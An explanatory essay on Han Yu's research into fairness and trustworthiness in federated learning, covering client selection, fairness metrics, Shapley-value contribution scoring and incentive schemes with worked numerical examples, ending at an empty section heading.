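# Han Yu on fairness and trustworthiness in federated learning

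## Federated learning and Yu's case for protecting those who supply the data

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data from many separate owners, each of whom keeps their own data. A group of hospitals can use it to build a shared diagnostic model without pooling patient records. A technology company can use it to improve the keyboard on its phones without collecting what people type. Researchers call the data owners clients, whether they are phones, hospitals or companies, and call the party that coordinates them the server.

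Han Yu is a computer scientist at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore who works on how federated learning systems should treat their clients. He earned his doctorate there in 2014 and is now a tenured associate professor. He co-wrote *Federated Learning*, which he describes as the first monograph on the subject, and in 2021 he co-founded the Trustworthy Federated Ubiquitous Learning (TrustFUL) Research Lab.

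### One round of training

Training runs in rounds, and most systems repeat the same steps in each:

1. The server picks some or all of the clients and sends them the current model.
2. Each of these clients trains the model for a while on its own data.
3. Each client sends back its update, meaning the change that this training made to the model's parameters. The records themselves stay put.
4. The server averages the updates, applies the result to the shared model and begins again.

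When the model is good enough, or the time runs out, the server hands out the finished version and any rewards.

The averaging in step 4 usually weights each client by its share of all the records. Suppose one client has 900 records and another has 100, and for some parameter the large client sends an update of 1.0 and the small one sends 3.0. The weighted average is 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.2, whereas a plain average would be 2.0. Without the small client, the result would be 1.0, so including it changes the result by only 0.2.

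The rule is reasonable if the aim is the lowest average error per record, because it gives every record equal weight. But it disadvantages small clients with unusual data. Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025), in *Fairness in Federated Learning*, reviewed 121 papers and found that weighting by dataset size remains the most widely adopted method. They argue that, over time, it produces models that fit the majority and perform poorly for small clients.

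None of this would matter much if all clients had similar data, because their updates would then be similar too. In practice the data are usually non-IID (not independent and identically distributed), which here means their distribution differs from client to client. Researchers often imitate this by splitting a public dataset unevenly. Stricker, Bermbach and Zirpins (2025), in *Analyzing the Impact of Participant Failures in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, divided a standard image collection among ten simulated clients, giving one client 2,737 pictures of a certain class and another 16.

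### Privacy law and the data exchange

Yu attributes the rise of federated learning to privacy law. "Around 2018, the field faced some sort of crisis," he says in AI Singapore's *AI Models that Protect your Privacy*, an article from the programme that funds his lab. The techniques of the day all needed direct access to raw data. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation meant that companies could no longer freely use the data they had collected, so researchers turned to a method that left the data where it was. This account explains the method's spread, including why hospitals and banks became interested, better than it explains its origin. The standard averaging method dates from 2017 and was first used on mobile phones.

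Yu wants to go well beyond compliance. He proposes a "trustable and auditable data trading exchange platform", like a stock exchange, on which people could trade the use of their data without exposing it. In one of his examples, the bank DBS wants to find likely customers from spending behaviour on the shopping platform Lazada and the ride-hailing app Grab. Federated learning could give the bank the useful knowledge while leaving the private records with Lazada and Grab. Those two firms would presumably want something in return, so somebody would have to decide what their data was worth.

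The TrustFUL Research Lab's website identifies two problems with federated learning. It currently needs a trusted central party, which is hard to find and can become a single point of failure. It also tends to give every participant the same final model regardless of how much each contributed, which the lab regards as unfair. The lab plans to let communities of data owners organise themselves, with fairness as one requirement alongside privacy, robustness and explainability.

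### The argument of the survey

Yu set out the case for fairness most fully with Yuxin Shi and Cyril Leung in *Towards Fairness-Aware Federated Learning*, a survey posted in 2021 and published in 2024 in *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems*. They argue that most research serves the interests of whoever runs the training and overlooks the clients.

They assume that clients are self-interested. Taking part uses a client's computation and bandwidth, and an attacker may infer private information from the updates. A company may also help improve a competitor's model. Clients therefore need a reason to join.

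The next premise is that unfairness can enter at four stages:

- **Selection.** A server that wants quick rounds will leave out slow devices, and their owners' data with them.
- **Optimisation.** The training itself can favour some clients over others. Shi, Yu and Leung imagine an image-recognition model that has seen many young users' phones and few of anyone else's, and so works badly for older people.
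- **Contribution evaluation.** The server estimates how much each client improved the model, and it may mistake an unusual update for a poor one.
- **Reward.** The server may pay too little or too late, or give a client that contributed a great deal the same model as one that contributed almost nothing.

The survey distinguishes seven notions of fairness across these stages. Its argument also requires that clients who feel unfairly treated will leave or never join, and that the model gets worse when they do. Yu repeated the point in *Contribution and Fairness-Aware Federated Learning*, a 2023 workshop talk, saying that success "rests on being able to continuously attract high quality data owners".

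The argument is that servers should be fair because they will otherwise lose data. This should persuade even an operator who cares nothing for the clients, but it is not obvious what it offers a client whose departure would not harm the server.

Such clients do seem to exist. Stricker and colleagues trained models with between four and ten simulated organisations over 20 rounds, with one organisation taking part in only two of them. When the other clients held similar data, they made up for much of the loss. In one run with four clients, the researchers estimated how much each had added to the model by the second round. The client with the most data scored 0.067 and another scored 0.005. The remaining two had negative scores, meaning that by this estimate they made the model slightly worse. If the server's operator treats clients fairly only because it benefits from doing so, it has no reason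 to treat those two fairly.

For a small client with rare data, the problem is instead that the server may not notice the damage. The same experiments also checked how clients score the finished model. With skewed data, the score was higher when the missing client was also missing from the scoring. The model could have become much worse for the people that client serves while the server's own figures improved.

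Yu and his co-authors offer a possible reply with their suggestion that clients could form collective opinions about servers and use them to press for equitable treatment. If word gets around, a server that mistreats a dispensable client damages its reputation among the indispensable ones. That only works if clients can switch to another server, and most research assumes that they cannot.

### What the field assumes

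Shi, Yu and Leung identify nine assumptions made throughout the research, two fundamental and seven simplifying. The fundamental assumptions are that the server and the clients are trustworthy. Three of the simplifying assumptions bear directly on the argument about participation: data owners always join when invited, each client devotes all its resources to the one training task, and there is a single server with no competitors.

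The assumption that clients are honest is hard to reconcile with the premise that they are self-interested. If a server pays by the quality or quantity of data, a self-interested client has reason to exaggerate, and several of the reward schemes in the survey rely on what clients report about themselves. The assumption of a trustworthy server is also doubtful, since Yu's own lab says such a party is hard to find. The survey's authors call the assumption of a single server unrealistic, and they expect that competing servers would have to offer better rewards. Without competition, a client can only accept the terms or stay out, so its threat to leave is much weaker.

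The assumption that every client joins when invited contradicts Yu's case, because bad treatment cannot deter a client that always joins. Researchers who study incentives mostly reject this assumption already.

### Does unfair treatment drive clients away?

The argument depends largely on the claim that people and organisations decide whether to participate based on how they are treated. Yashwanth, Singh and colleagues (2026) explored this in *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation* by simulating clients that can leave. Each client used the shared model and sent an update only if that model beat the client's own on held-out data. Under standard averaging, participation fell below 12% on two common image datasets. The first shared model, an average of very different local models, was bad for many clients, so they rejected it. The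 server then had fewer updates to work with, and the next model was worse.

The researchers' method adjusts the averaging weights so that more clients gain from the shared model. It kept participation at 51–54%. On one dataset it reached about 67% accuracy, compared with 17% for standard averaging.

If clients behave like this, the damage is severe, but the researchers assumed the exit rule rather than observing it. Real organisations probably would not give up after one poor round, and the results depend heavily on whether they do. When the researchers forced all clients to take part for the first five rounds, the accuracy of standard averaging on that dataset rose from 17% to 48%. The exit rule also takes no account of fairness as such. A simulated client stays if the model is useful to it, even in a grossly unequal federation that leaves it only slightly better off.

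The best source of evidence about real organisations is Kuo, Yadav and Smith's *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025). ("Cross-silo" federated learning takes place between organisations.) Between May and September 2025, they interviewed 21 people with experience of such projects, mostly in healthcare and finance, for 30 to 60 minutes each. They also compared how often each of 12 challenges came up in the interviews and in the 200 most-cited papers on the subject.

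The papers concentrated on technical problems, such as communication overhead and differences between clients' data, while the interviewees talked more about organisational ones. Many potential clients had never heard of federated learning, or kept their data in spreadsheets. Others had systems that already worked and saw no reason to switch. One researcher thought a project had failed because the researchers wanted it more than the company did. Privacy law, which in Yu's account pushed the field towards federated learning, also slowed it down, because rules differ between states and countries and each organisation's legal team has to approve.

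Clients counted fairness among their major concerns. They worried that whoever brought the least or the worst data would gain the most from a shared model. Their response was quite unlike what the research literature proposes. Federations tended to form among organisations of similar size, which made roughly equal contributions and all received the same model. Clients and platforms did not actively consider methods for scoring contributions. Kuo and colleagues found one real-world use of such methods, by academics working outside the clients' network. AI Singapore reports another, by Yu's lab with eight hospitals, but the practice looks rare.

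The interviews also bear on the survey's assumptions that clients are honest and the server is trustworthy. All the projects ran under legal contracts between organisations with established relationships, and every deployment had one trusted coordinator. The assumptions may be poor in general, but these organisations choose their partners and hire lawyers to make them roughly true. A contract will not stop an attack, but it gives the victim some means of retaliation.

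Overall, this supports a weaker claim than the survey's. Fair terms help determine whether a federation forms and who joins it. The study offers much less evidence about whether clients leave over unfair treatment once they have joined. One interviewee described a network with an "inner circle" that leads and an outer circle whose members are content to take part because they see the benefits. This suggests that organisations will accept unequal influence if the model is useful enough. A federation that achieves fairness by admitting only equals also does nothing for the small data owners it excludes.

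The interviewees were unlikely to include anyone who had turned down a federation because of its terms. Only four of the 21 worked for client organisations, while ten came from companies and groups that provide the platforms and seven were researchers. The study is also mostly about the United States, and it leaves out phones, for which the claim is probably even weaker. Yashwanth and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that phones comply, and a federation can easily do without one phone among a great many.

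Yu could fairly answer that he is concerned with "open collaboration settings", which his talk singled out, rather than closed groups under contract. Strangers trading data on an exchange would have no long relationship to rely on, so they might need an agreed way of measuring contributions to serve the purpose that contracts serve now. Several of the people Kuo and colleagues interviewed were interested in this kind of marketplace, but nobody has yet built one for federated learning.

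## Fair selection of clients and fair performance of the model

A marketplace for data would need terms that its members accept as fair, but researchers disagree about what fair means. Shi, Yu and Leung found seven definitions in use and sorted them in two ways. The first separates performance fairness, which requires the model to work about equally well for different clients or groups of people, from cooperation fairness, which concerns how the server picks and rewards clients. The second separates definitions that compare individual clients from those that compare groups.

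| Notion | Kind | Compares | Mainly protects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selection | Cooperation | Clients | Clients that the server would leave out |
| Performance distribution | Performance | Clients | Clients for which the model works badly |
| Good-intent | Performance | Groups | Users in the worst-served group |
| Group | Performance | Groups | Users whose group gets worse decisions |
| Contribution | Cooperation | Clients | Clients that contribute a lot |
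| Regret distribution | Cooperation | Clients | Clients still waiting for payment |
| Expectation | Cooperation | Clients | The same clients, as payments arrive over time |

An individual in this scheme is a client, so a hospital counts as one individual however many patients it treats.

The 2025 review by Taik and colleagues divides the field differently, into participation, performance, group and collaborative fairness. It puts good-intent fairness under performance fairness and the three reward notions under collaborative fairness. About 62% of the papers reviewed address performance or group fairness, and only about 8% address participation fairness. Client selection is one of the most studied steps in federated learning, but that research mostly aims to make training faster.

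### Giving slow clients a turn

Selection fairness means giving clients that rarely or never take part a better chance of being picked. It does not require the server to pick every client equally often.

Thresholds are a common cause of client exclusion. A server usually has to wait for the slowest update before averaging the updates, so it may accept only clients above a certain transmission speed or bandwidth. A phone with a consistently poor connection then never takes part. Its owner earns nothing, and the model becomes biased towards the data on faster phones.

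Huang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *An Efficiency-boosting Client Selection Scheme for Federated Learning with Fairness Guarantee*, guarantee that each client takes part in at least a share β of rounds in the long run. The server keeps a "virtual queue" for each client to track how far it has fallen behind that share. The queue grows by β every round and shrinks by 1 when the client takes part, but never goes below zero. With β = 0.15, sitting out ten rounds adds 1.5 to a client's queue.

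In each round the server looks for the set of clients that minimises

V × (time taken by the slowest chosen client) − (total debt owed to the chosen clients),

where V sets the importance of speed. Suppose that replacing a fast client, which is owed nothing, with a slow one would lengthen the round from 1 second to 4. With V = 1, the server makes the swap once it owes the slow client more than 3, which takes just over 20 rounds. With V = 20, it takes just over 400. Both settings satisfy the guarantee, because it concerns an average over an unlimited number of rounds. But if training stops after 300 rounds, the slow client never gets its turn under the larger V. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and in their simulations a larger V did delay fair treatment.

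The simulation had 40 clients of four different speeds, with at most eight taking part in each round. An equal division would give each client 20% of the rounds, so the guarantee of 15% was fairly generous. For models trained on two standard image collections, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, fairer selection led to higher final accuracy but slower training. Random selection gave the highest final accuracy but took the longest, so the advantage of the queues over random selection is speed.

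This supports Yu's claim that fairness benefits the server, at least if its operator can wait. The benefit to the clients is less clear. Taking part burdens them, so a guaranteed turn is worth having only if it brings a reward or a better model. Huang and colleagues want slow clients included mainly because those clients' data improve the model.

Another approach is to give weak devices less to do. Shi, Yu and Leung describe Federated Dropout, which sends clients a smaller version of the model, and FedProx, which lets each device do as much local training as it can manage. Both methods give the server less reason to exclude slow clients.

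### Several servers and one pool of clients

All these methods assume a single server. *Fairness-Aware Job Scheduling for Multi-Job Federated Learning* (Shi and Yu, 2024) instead presents FairFedJS, which schedules several training jobs whose servers draw clients from the same pool. Each client can work on only one job at a time.

FairFedJS keeps a queue for each type of data. If jobs request 30 clients with a certain type of data and get 25, the queue for that type grows by 5. A job chooses its clients earlier if the queue for its data is long, if it offers more pay per client, or if the clients it needs are cheap and reliable. It then picks clients with good reputations, after deducting points from those it has already used more often than average.

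Shi and Yu simulated six jobs and 50 clients. Twenty clients held Fashion-MNIST images, 20 held CIFAR-10 images and ten held both. Each job wanted ten clients, so demand exceeded supply by ten. The researchers measured unfairness by how much the queue lengths varied:

| Scheduling method | Unfairness, IID data | Unfairness, non-IID data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random order | 17.34 | 21.52 |
| Best existing method | 5.14 | 7.96 |
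| FairFedJS | 3.89 | 4.82 |

On average, FairFedJS scored 31.9% lower than the best existing method. Its training took about one round (1%) less, with comparable accuracy.

The improvement mainly benefits the jobs, and therefore the people who run the training. Shi and Yu report no measure of how evenly the jobs used the clients. The survey predicted that competition between servers would bring clients better rewards. FairFedJS has competing servers, but clients cannot use that competition to bargain. The jobs choose the clients, and the platform keeps whatever the jobs pay beyond the clients' costs.

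### Helping the clients with the worst results

A client that is selected may still receive a poor model, because standard training minimises the average loss (a measure of the model's errors) over all records.

Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, question whether this average is the right target. They imagine a model that learns mainly from expensive phones, 70% of whose owners are technical users, and then serves a population in which only 5% are. Since the server does not know the eventual mix of users, they have it prepare for the worst one. If Lₖ is the loss on client k's data and λₖ is that client's share of the eventual mix, the server looks for the model that minimises

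the maximum, over all possible mixes λ, of λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + … + λₙLₙ.

If any mix of clients is possible, the worst one consists entirely of the client with the highest loss. For two clients with losses of 0.2 and 0.8, the loss to reduce is 0.8.

Good-intent fairness applies this to groups of people by minimising the largest loss for any protected group. Mohri and colleagues note that this corrects only bias from the training procedure. If employers have underpaid women and the salary data reflect it, a model that predicts women's salaries accurately will reproduce the discrimination.

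Agnostic training can make the model much worse for other clients. In a small example from their paper, two clients have equal amounts of data. The correct answer is always "yes" for one client and random for the other. Standard training assigns "yes" a probability of 3/4, which gives a loss of 0.29 on the predictable data and 0.84 on the random data. Agnostic training lowers that probability to 1/2, which makes both losses 0.69. The worst loss falls by about 0.14, while the predictable client's loss more than doubles.

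The theoretical guarantees also weaken when there are many clients with few records each, so Mohri and colleagues suggest grouping clients into clusters. The method in *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) applies the same objective to large networks of phones.

Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, look for a compromise between the average client and the worst one. They use performance distribution fairness, by which one model is fairer than another if its performance is more uniform across clients. Their method, q-FFL, minimises

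the sum over clients of pₖ × Fₖ^(q+1) / (q+1),

where Fₖ is client k's loss and pₖ its ordinary weight. The effect is to multiply each client's usual influence on the next version of the model by Fₖ^q. Take two clients with equal ordinary weights and losses of 0.2 and 0.8. With q = 0 their weights stand at 1:1, as in standard training. With q = 1 the ratio is 1:4, and with q = 2 it is 1:16. A very large q brings the method close to agnostic training. All of this takes the losses that clients report on trust.

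Li and colleagues compared q = 0 with a larger q on four datasets. Accuracy changed as follows:

| Dataset | Average | Worst 10% of clients | Best 10% of clients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicle sensors | 87.3% → 87.7% | 43.0% → 69.9% | 95.7% → 94.0% |
| Synthetic data | 80.8% → 79.0% | 18.8% → 31.1% | 100% → 100% |
| Tweets | 65.1% → 66.5% | 15.9% → 23.0% | 100% → 100% |
| Shakespeare | 51.1% → 52.1% | 39.7% → 42.1% | 72.9% → 69.0% |

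On the vehicle data, the worst-served clients gained 27 points of accuracy and the best-served lost less than two, which is a very good result. Across the datasets, the variance in accuracy fell by 45% on average. However, the best value of q was 5 for the vehicle data and 0.001 for Shakespeare, so in practice the server has to tune it. Li and colleagues also tried training several models with different values of q and letting each client pick one, which gives clients more say.

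The method helps people whose data are hard to predict, whether or not they are disadvantaged. One test used US census records to predict income and compared people with and without a doctorate. A model trained the standard way was less accurate for people with doctorates, at 69.9% against 83.3% for everyone else. The largest value of q raised accuracy to 74.4% for people with doctorates and lowered it to 82.4% for everyone else.

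### What the fairness scores measure

Accuracy variance is the average squared difference between each client's accuracy and the mean. Jain's fairness index is the square of the sum of the accuracies, divided by n times the sum of their squares, where n is the number of clients. It ranges from 1/n to 1, and 1 means every client has the same accuracy.

Suppose three clients have accuracies of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6. The variance is 0.02 and the index is 2.4² / (3 × 1.98) = 0.97. If the first two accuracies fall to 0.6, the variance is 0 and the index is 1, which are perfect scores even though the change made two clients worse off and helped none.

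Researchers can reply that they also aim to keep average accuracy about the same. That aim rules out this case, because the average falls from 0.8 to 0.6, but it still allows 0.8 for everyone, where two clients lose 0.1 each and the third gains 0.2. Many people would think that a good trade. But a client that could reach 0.85 alone would then do better by leaving, and it would leave under the exit rule that Yashwanth and colleagues simulated. So performance fairness could drive away the good clients that Yu wants fairness to attract.

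Shi, Yu and Leung favour Jain's index because it shows how close a method comes to complete equality, whereas variance can only show which of two methods is more equal. They also recommend it for other purposes, such as checking how evenly clients take part. However, the result depends heavily on the quantity used. For the clients with accuracies of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, the index is 0.97, which suggests almost complete equality. Their error rates are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, so the model makes four times as many errors for one client as for each of the others, and the index for error rates is only 0.67. The variance is 0.02 in both cases.

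Group fairness requires a different measure because it aims to minimise differences in the model's decisions between groups, such as men and women. A common measure, demographic parity, is the difference between the rates at which two groups receive the positive decision. If a model approves loans for 60% of men and 40% of women, the difference is 0.2, and the ideal is 0. Equal opportunity compares the same rates, but only among people who merit approval.

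In federated learning, a model can be fair at each client but unfair overall. For example, a model might approve 80% of applicants at one bank and 20% at another, with no difference between men and women at either. If the first bank has 90 male and 10 female applicants, and the second has 10 male and 90 female, the model approves 74% of the men and 26% of the women overall. Each bank could truthfully report a gap of 0, even though the gap across the federation is 0.48.

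The population that uses the model may also differ from the one that supplied the data. *Fairness-aware Agnostic Federated Learning* (2020) combines a limit on unfair decisions with agnostic training, so that the limit holds even if the population changes. The paper predicts that a simpler version, which weights all records equally when applying the limit, would fail in that case.

### Choosing between the notions

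Shi, Yu and Leung consider it "not suitable" to compare the merits of the seven notions, because each serves different stakeholders. This is sensible advice for anyone seeking a single definition to use everywhere, but a particular project often has to favour one stakeholder over another. Whoever sets V or q decides how much a slow or badly served client should matter. Shi, Yu and Leung also judge whose interests deserve more weight when they make their main criticism, that researchers have neglected clients in favour of servers.

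Taik and colleagues give the example of banks training a shared fraud detector. The model with the best overall performance may mostly benefit the larger banks, while treating demographic groups equally within each bank may reduce overall accuracy. Rewarding banks for their contributions may penalise those that serve minorities. The reviewers do not rank the notions of fairness either, but they want developers to ask who could be harmed at each stage and to involve those people in the design. That is probably a better starting point than a list of definitions, but it does not settle what to do when every option harms someone.

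### Protecting the system or the people

The same review identifies five pitfalls in the research:

1. Researchers think only about servers and clients.
2. They test their methods on artificial clients.
3. They confuse protecting the system with protecting people.
4. They try to fix one stage of the process at a time.
5. They use one definition of fairness at a time.

Taik and colleagues consider Yu's survey part of a useful body of work, but they think this work too often treats fairness as an optimisation problem, separate from its social context.

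The criticism about servers and clients is partly right. Shi, Yu and Leung do say that good-intent and group fairness protect the model's eventual users. But their main argument relies on clients being able to leave, and a patient has no such power over a federation their hospital has joined. A model could also perform equally well at every hospital and still fail the same minority of patients at each.

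Fewer than 10% of the papers in the review tested their methods on data from the relevant field. Yu's survey contains no experiments, and its advice on evaluation covers metrics but not the choice of data. The criticism about lack of testing on data from the field does apply to FairFedJS, which Shi and Yu tested only on simulated clients holding public images.

The survey does better on the stages of training. It covers four of them and explains how a mistake in measuring contributions can lead to unfair selection and rewards. It covers less of what happens before training starts, such as the choice of problem. It also notes that no existing method addressed all the notions together. But it deliberately avoids comparing the notions, so it offers little help when two of them conflict.

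Confusing protection of the system with protection of people is a more serious problem for Yu. Taik and colleagues direct this criticism mainly at schemes that tie rewards to contributions, which account for 26 of the 121 papers. Such schemes are supposed to deter free-riders, who take the shared model and give little in return. The reviewers regard deterring free-riders as a matter of security rather than fairness. A client with scarce or unusual data can look like a free-rider, and if that client is a hospital, giving it a worse model harms its patients.

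Shi, Yu and Leung recognise this danger and warn that an unusual update may contain valuable knowledge, and that defences against attacks may filter out clients with rare data. Selection fairness also exists largely to help weak clients. They could add that free-riding harms other clients as well as the system. These are good answers to the charge that they overlook vulnerable clients, but the survey's basic reason for treating clients fairly is still that the federation needs them.

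Taik and colleagues accept that rewarding contributions may seem reasonable between companies of similar power, but Kuo and colleagues found that members of roughly this kind of federation were not considering it.

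## Measuring and rewarding each client's contribution

A federation must measure its clients' contributions before it can reward them, and it must do so without looking at anyone's data. Most of this research aims for contribution fairness, which requires each client's payoff to be proportional to its contribution to the model, so a hospital that contributed three times as much as another should receive three times the money. The hard part is deciding what counts as a contribution, because one measure can give a client a third of the budget while another gives it nothing.

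### Asking the clients

The simplest method is to ask clients how much data they have, how good it is and what taking part costs them, but they may exaggerate. In *A VCG-based Fair Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning*, Cong, Yu and colleagues (2020) try to prevent this with a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a payment rule under which participants do best by telling the truth. The server then pays every client the same price per unit of data quality.

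Shi, Yu and Leung also describe an auction in which clients bid a price per unit of the reputation they have built up in earlier training. If the bids are 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the server wants two clients, it takes the two lowest bidders and pays both 4 per unit. A winner gains nothing by bidding higher, and it loses its place if it bids above 4. The drawback is that newcomers have no reputation to bid with.

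These rules are better at getting clients to reveal their costs than the quality of their data, which the server cannot inspect. According to the survey, nobody can guarantee in practice that clients will report truthfully under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves scheme that Yu helped to design.

Alternatively, the server can judge each update separately, for instance by how closely it resembles the average of all updates. This does not rely on what clients report, but it rewards typical updates and so undervalues clients with rare data.

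### Leave-one-out and the Shapley value

Both remaining methods measure how much a client's participation improves the model. Leave-one-out compares the full model's score on a test set with the score of a model trained without that client. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is the average amount a client adds over all the orders in which the clients could join.

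Suppose clients A and B hold identical data and C holds different data. A model trained by A, B or both scores 0.6. A model trained by C alone scores 0.4, and one trained by C together with A, B or both scores 0.9. With no clients, the score is 0.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| A, C, B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
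| B, C, A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| C, A, B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| **Shapley value (average)** | **0.283** | **0.283** | **0.333** |
| **Leave-one-out** | **0** | **0** | **0.3** |

Under leave-one-out, A and B would get nothing, because the model does equally well if only one of them leaves, and C would get all of a $900 budget. Yet if A and B both left, the score would fall from 0.9 to 0.4. With Shapley values, A and B would get about $283 each and C about $333.

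A server could also pay each client for the value it added when it joined. *Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2020), which Yu co-wrote, calls this the "Labour Union" scheme. It encourages clients to join early, but in the example A would get 0.6 and B nothing only because A arrived first. The Shapley value removes this effect of arrival order.

The general formula, as Tu, Zhu and colleagues (2021) give it in *Incentive Mechanisms for Federated Learning*, is

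φᵢ = the sum, over every group S that excludes client i, of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where n is the number of clients, |S| is the size of the group and v is the score of the model that a group would produce. The fraction is the share of all joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before client i. With three clients, it is 1/3 for the empty group, 1/6 for each single client and 1/3 for the pair. A's value is therefore 1/3 × 0.6 + 1/6 × 0 + 1/6 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 0 = 0.283.

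Shi, Yu and Leung object that leave-one-out depends on who else takes part, so it does not reflect the actual value of a client's data. The Shapley value, which they present as the remedy, has the same problem to a lesser degree. If B had never joined, A would have received 0.55. B's arrival almost halves A's reward, although A's data are no worse. A buyer might think this reasonable, since a second copy is worth little, but it gives existing clients a reason to keep out clients with similar data.

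It also gives them a reason to pretend to be two clients. If B is really A under another name, A collects 0.567 instead of 0.55, and C's value falls from 0.35 to 0.333. The gain is small because C's data are mostly different. If A and C held identical data that scored 0.6, each would get 0.3. Registering twice would then raise A's total to 0.4 and cut C's to 0.2. Leave-one-out is not vulnerable to this trick. In the original example, it would give A 0.5 under one name and nothing under two.

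### Making the Shapley value affordable

An exact calculation requires a score for every possible group of clients, and n clients form 2ⁿ groups. Ten clients form 1,024 groups, and 30 form more than a billion. Training a separate model for each group would be impractical in most federations.

*GTG-Shapley* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which Yu co-wrote, avoids the retraining without giving clients extra work. The server stores every client's update from each round. To estimate how a group of clients would have done on its own, the server takes the shared model from the start of the round and adds only that group's updates, weighted by dataset size.

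The server still has to test all these rebuilt models. When the researchers timed an earlier method of this kind, testing took about 98.5% of the time needed to compute the values. GTG-Shapley reduces the number of tests in three ways:

- **Between rounds.** If a round barely changed the shared model's score, the server gives every client zero for that round and moves on.
- **Within a round.** The server adds clients one at a time in a sampled order. Once the rebuilt model scores almost as well as the full one, the remaining clients get zero for that order without further tests.
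- **Guided sampling.** Clients at the front of an order tend to get most of the credit, so the server rotates clients through the front positions and randomises the rest. This makes the estimates settle down sooner.

In the example with A, B and C, the order A, C, B reaches 0.9 after two clients. The server can stop there and give B a contribution of zero, which is exact for that order.

The rebuilding step introduces an error that more sampling cannot remove. After the first round, the shared model already reflects every client's earlier contributions, so the server never tests a model trained entirely without a given client. The method instead estimates what each client added in each round, given the earlier rounds, and sums these estimates.

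Liu and colleagues tested GTG-Shapley on handwritten digits divided among ten simulated clients. In one setting, all the clients had the same amount of similar data. In the others, the clients had different mixes of digits, different amounts of data, wrong labels or noisy images. With so few clients, the researchers could compute exact Shapley values by retraining for every group of clients. GTG-Shapley was faster than all five rival estimators in every setting and the most accurate overall.

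GTG-Shapley's most impressive result, running 7.4 times as fast as the best rival, came when clients had similar data in equal amounts. Such a federation hardly needs the method, because dividing the money equally would be about right. Its estimates were within 0.01 of the exact values in every setting except the one where clients held different mixes of digits. It still did better than its rivals there, but that is the setting where a federation would most want to know who contributed what.

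In further tests, guided sampling accounted for much of the accuracy. A simplified version that calculated the values once, after training, was two to three times faster than its round-by-round equivalent but gave the worst estimates of all the variants.

### The eight-hospital project

Yu's group applied the method with Yidu Cloud, a healthcare technology company in Beijing. According to AI Singapore, one of Yidu's clients, a pharmaceutical company, wanted to predict whether acute leukaemia would return after a stem cell transplant. Eight hospitals had relevant records, but staff with no training in machine learning had labelled them, and the quality varied a lot. The company wanted to pay more for better data without seeing any of it.

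The resulting system, Contribution-Aware Federated Learning (CAreFL), uses GTG-Shapley to score the hospitals. Liu explains in the slide presentation *CAreFL* that the scoring also identifies a "best subset", the group of clients whose combined updates produce the best model. The server can then send out that model instead of the average of all clients' updates. The pharmaceutical company gets a report on each hospital's contribution, which it can use to divide its budget and to explain the payments if a hospital asks.

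Yidu Cloud began using the system in March 2021. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022) report in *Contribution-Aware Federated Learning for Smart Healthcare* that it evaluated contributions 2.84 times faster than the best existing approach and improved average accuracy by 2.62% over the previous system.

This is valuable evidence that contribution scores can work outside a simulation. But the two figures measure speed and accuracy, not whether the hospitals thought the payments were fair. Leaving out poor updates presumably explains some of the improvement in accuracy, and the company benefits from that whether or not it divides the money well.

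The best subset is also a poor basis for payment. Yu says the reported contributions are based on "how much of their data was actually used". In the earlier example, A and C reach 0.9 without B, so a server could leave B out without hurting performance. If payment depended only on use, B would get nothing for data identical to A's. The Shapley value avoids this result, so a federation that uses both tools needs to choose the model and set the payments separately.

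### Paying clients from later revenue

The pharmaceutical company had a budget to divide, but many federations would have no money until someone sold the finished model. Their clients bear costs during training and then wait to be paid. *A Sustainable Incentive Scheme for Federated Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents the Federated Learning Incentivizer (FLI), designed for this situation, which decides how to divide each instalment of revenue as it arrives.

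The scheme tracks each client's regret, which is the gap between what the client should have received and what it has received so far, adjusted for how long it has waited. It is designed to keep differences in regret between clients small (regret distribution fairness) and to reduce their regret as evenly as possible as the instalments are paid (expectation fairness).

Suppose a federation owes one hospital 60 and another 30, both have waited equally long, and the first 30 of revenue arrives. Giving it all to the first hospital leaves each owed 30, which is ideal for regret distribution fairness, but the second hospital's regret has not fallen. Paying them 20 and 10 instead reduces each debt by a third, which seems closer to expectation fairness, but leaves debts of 40 and 20. Tu and colleagues credit FLI with achieving both of these and contribution fairness simultaneously. If so, it must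 be by compromise, since no division of this first instalment fully satisfies both regret distribution fairness and expectation fairness.

FLI makes the compromise by maximising, at each payout,

(weight × collective utility) − (expected growth in accumulated regret).

Tu and colleagues call this a "value-minus-regret drift" problem, where drift means expected growth. The first term favours clients that have contributed more high-quality data, and the second favours those with large unpaid claims. The approach resembles the method for giving slow phones a turn, except that the server tracks unpaid rewards instead of missed rounds.

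A later auction scheme in *Hire When You Need to* (2023) has an objective of the same general form, but the regret there belongs to the party that hires data owners and may spend its money badly. It gives extra weight to large backlogs of regret. For the two hospitals, the squared debts add up to 30² + 30² = 1,800 if the first hospital gets the whole instalment, and 40² + 20² = 2,000 if they share it in proportion. The first total is lower, so on that measure alone the first hospital should get everything. The second hospital's claim would then grow as it waited.

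Unlike a single contribution score, FLI accounts for the fact that a payment next month is worth more than the same payment in three years. However, it takes the contribution estimates as given, so it will divide the money wrongly if they are wrong. It also cannot protect clients if the model never makes money.

### Paying clients with better models

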